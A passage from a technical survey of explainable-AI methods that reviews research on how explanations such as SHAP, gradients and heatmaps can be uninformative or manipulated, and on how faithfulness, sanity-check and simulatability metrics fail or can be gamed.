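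These theorems do not rule out success for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, for small enough changes, a plain gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while SHAP and integrated gradients may fail. This is compatible with the finding that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. How small the change must be depends on the model's curvature, which the gradient doesn't measure.

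Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, since requiring a guarantee for the worst-case model might be too strict. For a family of very simple polynomials with one random coefficient, a complete and linear attribution differed in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then tested networks trained on real data, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs, they compared what the attributions implied with what happened when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. One task was to tell whether increasing or decreasing the feature raised the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close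 to guessing on images. The failures therefore aren't confined to models constructed for a proof.

The alternative they recommend is to query the model directly. Suppose its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the reader wants to know whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$. A test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability at least

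$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a probability of 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that handling ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries for a probability over 90%. Even with the cap on steepness, SHAP and integrated gradients can still do no better than guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for the opposite case, a very simple model with one group of correlated features. It argues that scores for groups of features can represent such a function, but separate scores for each feature can't. So even when an attribution for a simple model has some content, it may not be adequate for every purpose.

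### Does the test of informativeness ask too much?

One objection is that a local explanation is supposed to account for a single decision, so it is unfair to judge it by what it reveals about others. Günther and colleagues reply that all practical methods compute their explanations from the model's behaviour at other inputs, whether nearby or across the data, so an explanation should carry information about that behaviour. They also doubt that anyone could formally judge the quality of an explanation in isolation.

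A more serious problem is that the test excludes probabilistic information. Under it, an anchor with 95% precision counts as uninformative for deep trees. But if a bank refuses 95% of the people who satisfy a rule, a reader who predicts refusal for a random one of them will be right 95% of the time. The test excludes this information because it allows the model to be chosen after the sample is drawn. For any 20 people covered by the rule, some tree with 95% precision approves them all. A real bank chooses its model before anyone draws the sample, so the chance that it approves all 20 random people covered by the rule is about $10^{-26}$.

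SHAP scores also carry some information of this kind, because their sum reveals the average prediction. For deep trees and continuous features they offer little more, since the outputs on the applicant's lines concern a negligible share of the population. Gradients and weak counterfactuals don't reveal even an average, because without further assumptions, a model can have the required gradient or counterfactual and still treat all but a tiny share of people in any way. The objection therefore overturns the verdict on anchors but not the verdict on gradients and weak counterfactuals.

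A reader could also rely on what models are usually like. If most trained networks are fairly smooth, a gradient will probably predict nearby outputs well. Günther and colleagues consider the argument that a bank is unlikely to use a strange decision boundary, and reply that the applicant can't take this for granted. Their reply is most convincing when the provider has a motive to deceive, as in Anders and colleagues' credit example, where the bank chose an unusual model so that the reader's normal expectations would be wrong. A developer who trained a model in a standard way and can measure its curvature has better grounds for relying on experience with other models.

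Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the reader is assumed to know. Gradients are informative if the reader knows that the function is a polynomial of limited degree, but uninformative if the reader knows only that it is a polynomial. They are trivial if the reader already knows that the function is linear and what its slopes are. Günther and colleagues intend this dependence, because an informative explanation must add to what the reader already knows.

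But the negative theorems use model classes so large that ordinary evidence fails too. If the model may be a tree of any depth, someone who has seen a million of its decisions still can't deduce the next one. The theorems show that an explanation can't replace knowledge about the model, so the reader can deduce little when a provider withholds that knowledge.

The framework deals with features in a table, but its theorems are about lists of real numbers, so they also formally cover the pixels of an image. Günther and colleagues did not study images specifically, but they note that their framework fits earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist attack are often recognisable to people. The proof for SHAP assumes that no two people have exactly the same value for a feature, so it doesn't carry over directly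 to yes/no features such as gender, although the researchers expect many of their results to hold under weaker assumptions.

Finally, the test answers yes or no, when a user would want to know how much an explanation reveals. The 2025 version did contain a quantity, the Rademacher complexity of a class of models, which measures how well the class can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i).$$

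A fair coin toss sets each $\sigma_i$ to 1 or −1. Suppose there is only one other person, and the model may give them any output from −1 to 1. Whichever way the coin lands, some model's output matches it, so the complexity is 1. If an explanation fixes that person's output at 1, the output matches the coin half the time and has the opposite sign half the time, so the complexity is 0.

An explanation was informative under this definition if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$, but the researchers used only the direction of the difference, not its size. The comparison also fails if outputs are unbounded, because both complexities can be infinite. The revised definition avoids this problem by comparing outputs directly. It is also weaker, so any explanation that is informative under the old definition is informative under the new one.

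An explanation can count as informative under either definition and still be nearly useless. The proof that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth needs a sample at least as large as the number of leaves, which can exceed a billion for a depth of 30. Gradients count as informative under any finite cap $\beta$ on curvature. With a slope of 0.2, the output is certain to rise for up to 4 units in the direction of the gradient when $\beta=0.1$, but only for up to 0.0004 units when $\beta=1000$. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which values of $\beta$ allow a practically useful explanation, and they leave measuring information to future work.

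## Do the usual metrics register the damage?

Most researchers who test an attack report how much the explanation changed, and some score the explanation against the model's behaviour. Developers designed both kinds of metric to compare explanation methods on models that nobody had manipulated, and an attacker can often get good scores on them. Researchers seldom try to measure how much a reader can no longer infer about the model.

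### How far did the explanation move?

Baniecki and Biecek require that an attack make the explanation differ from the original, but their condition does not specify how to measure the difference. The choice depends on the attacker's aim, according to an online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre. Researchers measure similarity to the target explanation if the attacker wants a particular false one, and dissimilarity from the original if the attacker only wants to disrupt it. The Fooling Success Rate of Heo and colleagues counts how often such a measure passes a threshold.

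For two lists of scores $a$ and $b$ over $d$ features, the mean squared error is $\frac1d\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$. Pearson correlation ignores differences in average and scale, and rank correlation (Spearman's) applies the same formula to the features' ranks. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two lists have in common. For heatmaps, many researchers prefer the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch:

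$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{\epsilon_1+2\,m_a m_b}{\epsilon_1+m_a^2+m_b^2}\times\frac{\epsilon_2+2\,c_{ab}}{\epsilon_2+v_a+v_b}.$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each map's scores in a patch, $c_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two maps, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants.

Suppose an unaltered explanation gives three features the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table compares two alterations of these scores. SSIM is calculated with the three scores as a single patch and the SSIM constants set to zero.

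| Altered scores | Squared error | Pearson | Rank correlation | SSIM | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doubled: (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.153 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Top two swapped: (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0 |

By squared error, doubling does more than twice as much damage as swapping. In every other column, swapping does more damage. Which measure is appropriate depends on how the reader uses the scores. The swap misleads an applicant who wants to know the main reason for a refusal, but the doubling does not. However, a reader who knows that the model is linear and uses the scores as slopes to predict other decisions would, with doubled scores, expect every change to have twice its real effect.

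None of these measures distinguishes a misleading explanation from an uninformative one. If a provider swaps the top two scores in every explanation, readers will draw false conclusions, but an auditor who discovers the rule can swap the scores back and recover the original explanations. If the provider instead gives every applicant (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), whatever the model does, the auditor can recover nothing. For the applicant in the table, the squared error is 0.06 in both cases.

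A distance of zero between the explanations before and after an attack doesn't show that any content was preserved. The gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, before and after any attack, so it had no content to lose. An explanation can also change without losing content, and sometimes it should. Rawal and colleagues require a metric to favour a changed explanation when a second model makes similar predictions by a different mechanism.

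The measures also give conflicting results on real heatmaps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the researchers replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and compared its built-in explanation maps before and after. The maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests they were nearly identical. Yet their rankings of the image patches were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. Rank correlation has a different weakness. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that most entries in a weather-forecasting network's attributions are almost zero, and that these meaningless entries inflate the rank correlation.

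### Does the explanation match the model's responses?

Faithfulness tests alter the input as the explanation suggests and record how the model's output changes, so they need no earlier explanation for comparison. The deletion test erases pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the prediction depends on the highest-scored pixels, the curve falls quickly, so a small area under it counts as good. The insertion test restores pixels in the same order, and a large area counts as good.

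For text, researchers usually test a set $R$ of highlighted words. Let $s(x)$ be the model's confidence in its original prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in $s$ after deleting $R$, which should be large. Sufficiency, as originally defined, is the drop after keeping only $R$, which should be small.

Two other tests use the scores themselves instead of their order. Infidelity asks whether the scores $\phi$ predict the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

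$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Faithfulness correlation takes random sets of features of a fixed size, replaces each set with neutral values, and computes the Pearson correlation between the drop in $s$ and the sum of the scores in the set.

These tests can contradict each other even on a model that isn't designed to mislead. Suppose a bank's model gives half a point to anyone who has a salary or a guarantor, and half a point to anyone who has both a clean record and a local address. An applicant has all four and scores 1. An explanation that names the clean record has a comprehensiveness of 0.5, because deleting the record lowers the score by half a point. One that names the salary has a comprehensiveness of 0, because the guarantor still secures that half point. The salary does better on sufficiency, because it scores half a point alone,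 while the clean record alone scores nothing.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. They attribute this to the word "faithful" rather than to measurement error, because the word doesn't specify what the explanation claims (for example, that the decision depended on a feature, or that the feature was enough) and each metric assumes a different claim.

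### When the attacker answers the test

Infidelity can completely fail to detect an attack, as Anders and colleagues' credit model shows. The bank changed the weights on gender, income and tax from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, which made gender look negligible in the gradient. The altered score is linear, so its gradient predicts the effect of every change exactly and infidelity is 0, the best possible value. If the bank had shown applicants the original weights, infidelity would have been very large, even though those weights describe its decisions just as well and reveal the discrimination.

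Restricting the test to realistic changes does not help in this case, because income and tax then move together, the two large weights cancel, and both explanations score a perfect 0. The restriction stops the bank from influencing the test through impossible applicants. But the damage comes from how a person reads the individual weights, and infidelity measures only the error in their combined prediction.

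The scaffolding attack produces a worse result, because an auditor who relied on these metrics would prefer the false explanation to the true one. In the earlier example, Ann received a high-risk label because of her race, but SHAP gave race a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature $u$ a score of 1. When an auditor tests that explanation by replacing her $u$ with the background value, the wrapper classifies the input as a probe and passes it to the harmless model. The output drops from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect. Keeping only $u$ gives an output of 1, so sufficiency is perfect too. Race, the true explanation, gets the worst possible value on both metrics because the harmless model ignores it.

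Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper around a classifier to change only its metric scores. They trained a BERT language model to distinguish complete texts, texts reduced to the highlighted words, and texts with those words removed. The wrapper passed complete texts to the original classifier, so predictions on them stayed the same, and the explanations typically did too. It assigned the predicted class full confidence when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when those words were removed. The table gives comprehensiveness before and after the wrapper was added, with the top 10% of words highlighted. Movies is a set of film reviews, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions.

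| Source of the highlighted words | Movies, before | Movies, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After the manipulation, words chosen at random scored better than any genuine method had before it. The score had plenty of room to improve because the original film classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words. The wrapper cut that confidence to 1.6%. Sufficiency rose much less on the film reviews because it was already near its limit.

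This problem can arise without deliberate manipulation. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) points out that faithfulness scores for text depend on a model's behaviour on degenerate, masked inputs. That behaviour is undefined and can vary dramatically from one model to the next, so a low score may reflect it as easily as a bad explanation.

Deletion tests do catch some attacks. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained so that their gradients highlighted an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner of every image. Gradient-based explanations of these networks did significantly worse in a pixel-removal test. Heo and colleagues exposed a false heatmap by corrupting pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them. In both cases, the attacker had manipulated the explanation but had not tried to control the outputs on images with missing pixels. A good deletion score is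 therefore weak evidence that a provider who knows the test is being honest, although a bad score can still reveal a careless attack.

### Removing features and retraining

An auditor can avoid relying on outputs the attacker controls by training a new model. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the features an explanation scores highest from every training and test example, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on altered images, the altered test images resemble its training data. When Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019, they found that many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

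Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced that result and traced much of it to negative scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts as evidence for another class, but it may still belong to the object in the picture. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so those with negative scores remain, and the new network learns to recognise the object from them. With 90% of pixels deleted, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random deletion on three image datasets.

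Redundant features also distort the result. In the credit data, deleting income and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because income can be calculated exactly from tax, so an explanation that named income would score as worthless under ROAR.

Cai and colleagues reverse the procedure: they keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest, so high accuracy afterwards indicates a better explanation. The version that needs the least computation freezes the explained network's hidden layers and retrains only its final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this takes about a hundredth of the computation. By this measure, integrated gradients ranked first in all the small tests, but on a large transformer, SwinT, it was almost indistinguishable from random choice.

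One possible reason is cancellation. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0, even though changing either one alone changes the output.

Retraining is a limited defence against manipulation because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, which shows what the data contain rather than what the provider's model does with them. Freezing the hidden layers keeps more of the suspect model in the test, but this requires the model's weights and suitable training data, which an outside auditor rarely has. Cai and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, so how the method would score a manipulated one is unknown.

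### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues altered the model instead of the input. An edge detector's outlines can look like a convincing heatmap, although it uses no model. To test whether an explanation method was similarly independent of the model, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If an explanation stays the same in either test, it can't depend on what the network learned.

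Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two failing methods stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had scrambled the weights in several blocks of the network. Rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, argue that the maps stayed similar because both methods multiply by the input, which carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. For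 example, a black pixel with a value of 0 scores 0 under any network. They also found that the conclusions for images don't carry over directly to text.

Later critics accepted the principle of the test but disputed its results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it correctly. They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. It also passed a test on pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. They concluded that a carefully performed test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

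*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that two metrics contradict each other. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in tests that scrambled the model's weights, but clearly beat the gradient methods in tests that blurred important parts of the image and measured the drop in the prediction. One cause is SSIM, whose second factor is almost zero for two independent patches of random noise because their covariance is zero. A method that output new random noise for every image would therefore get nearly the best possible score when the weights are scrambled, and raw gradients of deep networks do resemble noise.

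The other cause is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger share of a positive output only about 3% of the time. A faithful explanation should therefore keep some of its old structure, and a method can improve its score by becoming less faithful. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

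It is also easy to make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that gradient times input and LRP pass if they keep only the scores that remain after a comparison among all the classes. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over noisy samples, and the other avoids biased similarity measurements.

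The test is still used, but it carries less authority. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the metrics of fidelity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic while citing its shortcomings. In that second paper, scrambling the last three layers of VGG16 left maps from the paper's SplitLRP method with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and reports rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions instead. SplitLRP barely responded to the scrambling by those two measures but responded a good deal by SSIM, so the test's result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure eight years after the test appeared.

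The weight-scrambling test is poorly suited to detecting deliberate manipulation. Anders and colleagues retrained a network so that its explanation showed a "42" in place of a heatmap. Scrambling the network's weights should destroy the 42, because the attacker put it there through the weights, so the explanation method would pass. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, such as one that gives every applicant the same scores, but it can't show that an explanation that depends on the model is true. Passing also doesn't guarantee that an explanation has content, since plain gradients pass even though they are uninformative for differentiable functions in general.

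### Scores made to order

Like the provider, researchers who propose a new explanation method have an interest in these metrics. They want their method to score well, and they choose the metric and its settings.

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) set out to score well on the deletion and insertion tests with heatmaps that people can't interpret. Their method, SHAPE, hides random parts of an image 6,000 times and scores each pixel by the average change in the prediction when that pixel is hidden. The maps are mostly scattered blotches, many of them away from the object. The table gives the average areas under the curves for SHAPE, Grad-CAM and RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks.

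| | ResNet50: insertion, deletion | ResNet101: insertion, deletion | VGG16: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.684, 0.223 | 0.687, 0.174 | 0.614, 0.118 |
| RISE | 0.769, 0.091 | 0.788, 0.150 | 0.755, 0.099 |
| SHAPE | 0.771, 0.104 | 0.844, 0.088 | 0.731, 0.101 |

SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on both tests for every network and roughly matched RISE. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that evaluation still needs human judgement. But a map that people can't read may be faithful, since a network can rely on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. SHAPE hides pixels and records the effect, which is nearly what the deletion test does. Its success shows that these scores don't measure whether a person can learn anything from the map, but it doesn't show whether the map is false.

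*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that post-processing a heatmap by blurring it improved its insertion score but worsened its deletion score. The paper's comparison with other methods therefore used blurred maps for insertion and unblurred maps for deletion.

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström searched systematically for settings that would favour a chosen explanation method. They compared LRP, plain gradients and Kernel SHAP by a deletion score, and varied how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attributions first. All the options were common in published work. On handwritten digits, plain gradients scored best when uniform noise replaced the pixels (20.2, against 23.9 for Kernel SHAP and 25.2 for LRP, where lower is better). When blurring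 replaced them, LRP scored best (19.3, against 23.0 for gradients and 24.9 for Kernel SHAP). On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three come first. On ImageNet, plain gradients stayed first under all the settings the search selected, though sometimes by less than 1%.

Wickstrøm and colleagues address this by ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, the averages across all datasets were 0.29 for LRP (standard deviation 0.14), 0.31 for Kernel SHAP (0.31) and 0.41 for gradients (0.30). The differences between methods are small compared with the variation across settings, so the averages don't reliably show which method is best. Someone also has to decide which settings are acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues concede that a poor choice could make manipulation easier.

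### Judging explanations by their own standard

Cai and colleagues describe a paradox behind these disputes. Checking an explanation requires knowledge of how the model works, and people want the explanation because they lack that knowledge. A metric has to substitute some standard for the missing answer, and an explanation method built on the same standard will score well. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects that some metrics mainly compute how closely a method resembles the metric. In the simplest case, researchers check whether the scores add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey note that some methods pass this test trivially because they are built to guarantee that sum.

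American lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons", and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with Shapley values. Their procedure takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, divides it among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a notice of fixed length, this choice maximises a version of faithfulness correlation in which random sets of groups are drawn using SHAP's weighting. A bank that checked the procedure with this metric would therefore always get the best possible result, whether or not the weighting and the reference profile suited the applicant.

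A milder form of the objection applies to Cai and colleagues' evidence for their own metric. They expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would rank first, and they counted it as support for the metric when it did. But integrated gradients measures each feature against a baseline, and the test used the same baseline to fill in deleted features.

Testing metrics on cases where the right answer is known avoids this circularity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to create pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and counts how often a metric scores the more faithful one higher. Another test is to damage an explanation deliberately and see whether its score falls. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did this with a metric that turns explanations into a predictor of the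 model's outputs. The researchers shuffled the explanations' values, replaced them with noise of the same size, and added increasing amounts of noise to intact explanations. As the added noise increased, the score fell steadily for all four explanation methods, reaching zero when the noise was between one and two times as large as the explanation's own variation.

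## How much of a model can be rebuilt from its explanation?

Günther and colleagues classify an explanation as informative or uninformative, but their definition doesn't measure how much information it conveys. One way to measure this is to have someone study explanations of a model and then predict its outputs on other inputs. If they predict better than someone who saw no explanations, the difference measures how much the explanations conveyed. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its behaviour in this way.

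### People as predictors

Such tests are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation usually comes with a predicted probability, so participants who see the explanation of a test input can copy the answer. If the model is usually right, they can also score well by solving the task themselves and ignoring the model.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests that avoid both problems. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and its explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal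 balanced the inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so guessing the true answer did not help.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and the Adult census data. LIME raised participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output on the census data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% without explanations. Comparisons with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 10 points, from 63%. No other improvement, including those from anchors, was statistically significant. These two results are uncertain, because the study made 20 comparisons at the 5% level, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict which ones helped them.

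### Student models, and what they already know

A machine-learning model can study thousands of examples, which few people would do. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, train a student model $f_S$ to imitate the explained model, or teacher, $f_T$. They measure the student's simulation accuracy on new inputs:

$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathbf 1\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big].$$

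An explanation's value is the accuracy a student gains from having explanations during training. The student gets none during the test, because they could reveal the answer. To check this safeguard, Pruthi and colleagues used a trivial explanation that highlights the first tenth of a film review if the prediction is positive and the second tenth if it is negative. A student given this explanation during the test could decode every prediction without learning anything about the teacher.

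The table shows the simulation accuracy of a BERT student trained to give the highlighted words larger attention weights. These weights are numbers inside the network that control how strongly it uses each word.

| Source of the highlighted words | 1,000 training reviews | 2,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Trivial explanation | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
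| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Teacher's attention weights | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The gains depend on how much other training data the student has. In a question-answering task, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 training examples and nothing with 16,000. The method therefore measures how many examples an explanation can replace, a number that is not a fixed property of the explanation.

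Pruthi and colleagues also ran a test with 30 people. Those shown LIME explanations predicted 68% of the teacher's outputs, compared with 69% for those shown attention weights and 75% for those shown randomly highlighted words. The differences were not statistically significant, and they do not support the students' ranking. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites this mismatch as a reason to design automated tests around what a person would see.

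Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. A capable student can find patterns in the training data that the explanation never conveyed, so its score reflects its own ability as well as the explanation. Some of Pruthi and colleagues' results fit this. For one simpler student, randomly highlighted words raised accuracy from 71.1% to 75.8%, more than the DeepLIFT method did, although the gain was not statistically significant. Rankings of explanation methods also agreed only moderately between students and training strategies, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes limiting the student by giving it a simpler architecture or less data, but someone has to choose the limit.

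Large language models make the problem worse because they can already do many of the tasks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Given only a task description and the class names, a language model correctly predicted over 70% of the outputs on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, the language model must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

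Explanations added little to these scores. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the language models could no longer guess them. The best-scoring explanation then only named the predicted class, which revealed what each label stood for but not how the classifier worked.

An explanation can also convey information about the task instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language model the step-by-step reasoning of another model, Llama-3-8B, and asked it to predict Llama's answer to a different question about the same passage. The reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24 points. It also raised the accuracy of predictions about other models' answers by an average of 18 points, so most of the gain was not specific to Llama. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations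 from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, so the measured value of an explanation also depends on who is predicting.

### Measuring explanations in bits

Information theory seems to offer a measure that doesn't depend on a particular student. The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $A$ from learning $B$:

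$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose a reader thinks a bank is equally likely to approve or refuse another applicant, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If an explanation lets the reader predict the decision with 90% accuracy either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the explanation supplied 0.53 bits.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses mutual information to produce explanations, training a network to pick, for each input, the $k$ features that together carry the most information about the model's output. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) uses mutual information to score existing explanations. It defines an explanation's relevance as its mutual information with the input, and its informativeness as its mutual information with the prediction.

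Informativeness in this sense is nearly the opposite of explanatory content, because an explanation that only repeats the prediction gets the highest possible score. Even a list of highlighted words can encode the prediction. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explaining only the predicted class can make that class look likelier than it is.

Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness in EVAL-X, a benchmark in which a separate model predicts the label from the highlighted words. They took only the predicted label from the classifier and highlighted words typical of that label. The resulting explanations passed the benchmark's check for explanations that merely encode the label.

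The better target is the model's behaviour on other inputs, given the prediction the reader already has. But mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited ability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. They restrict the reader to a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules and define the usable information that $E$ provides about $Y$ as

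$$I_{\mathcal V}(E\to Y)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log h[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log h[E](Y)\big].$$

The first term is the reader's smallest possible average prediction error without $E$, and the second is the smallest possible with $E$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every rule, the result is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear rules with normally distributed errors of fixed size, the result is the variance in $Y$ that a linear regression explains.

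The restriction matters in the earlier example of a provider that swaps the top two scores in every explanation. The swap leaves mutual information unchanged because an auditor who knows the rule can undo it, but usable information falls for a reader who can only take the scores at face value. Neither quantity can be negative, because under both definitions the reader can ignore the explanation. A misleading explanation can therefore score zero, the same as an empty one.

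Mutual information is also difficult to estimate. Xu and colleagues note that estimates become unreliable when there are many variables. The estimator that Zhu and Rudzicz use for relevance can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, which is 6 bits for 64 examples. Usable information is easier to estimate, but it depends on $\mathcal V$, and choosing $\mathcal V$ amounts to choosing a student.

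*The Query Channel* (2026) applies information theory to the explanation method itself. Identifying which $k$ of $d$ features matter takes $\log_2\binom dk$ bits if every combination is equally likely, or about 14 bits for 5 features out of 20. A method such as LIME queries the model on altered copies of the input. If the model answered each query with only a yes or no, the method would need at least 14 queries to identify the features reliably, and more if the answers were noisy.

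### A predictor made by addition

Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) use a sum of curves in place of a student model. They turn an explanation method's output into one curve per feature, add the curves, and test how well the sum predicts the model's outputs on unseen records.

Two of the four methods they tested already produce such curves. A partial dependence plot shows, for each value of a feature, what the average prediction would be if everyone had that value and their other features stayed the same. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in the prediction as a feature moves through a series of narrow intervals, using only records that lie in each interval. SHAP and LIME explain one record at a time, so their scores need converting:

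1. The software computes attributions for a sample of training records. LIME produces slopes, so the software multiplies each slope by the distance between the record's value and the feature's average.
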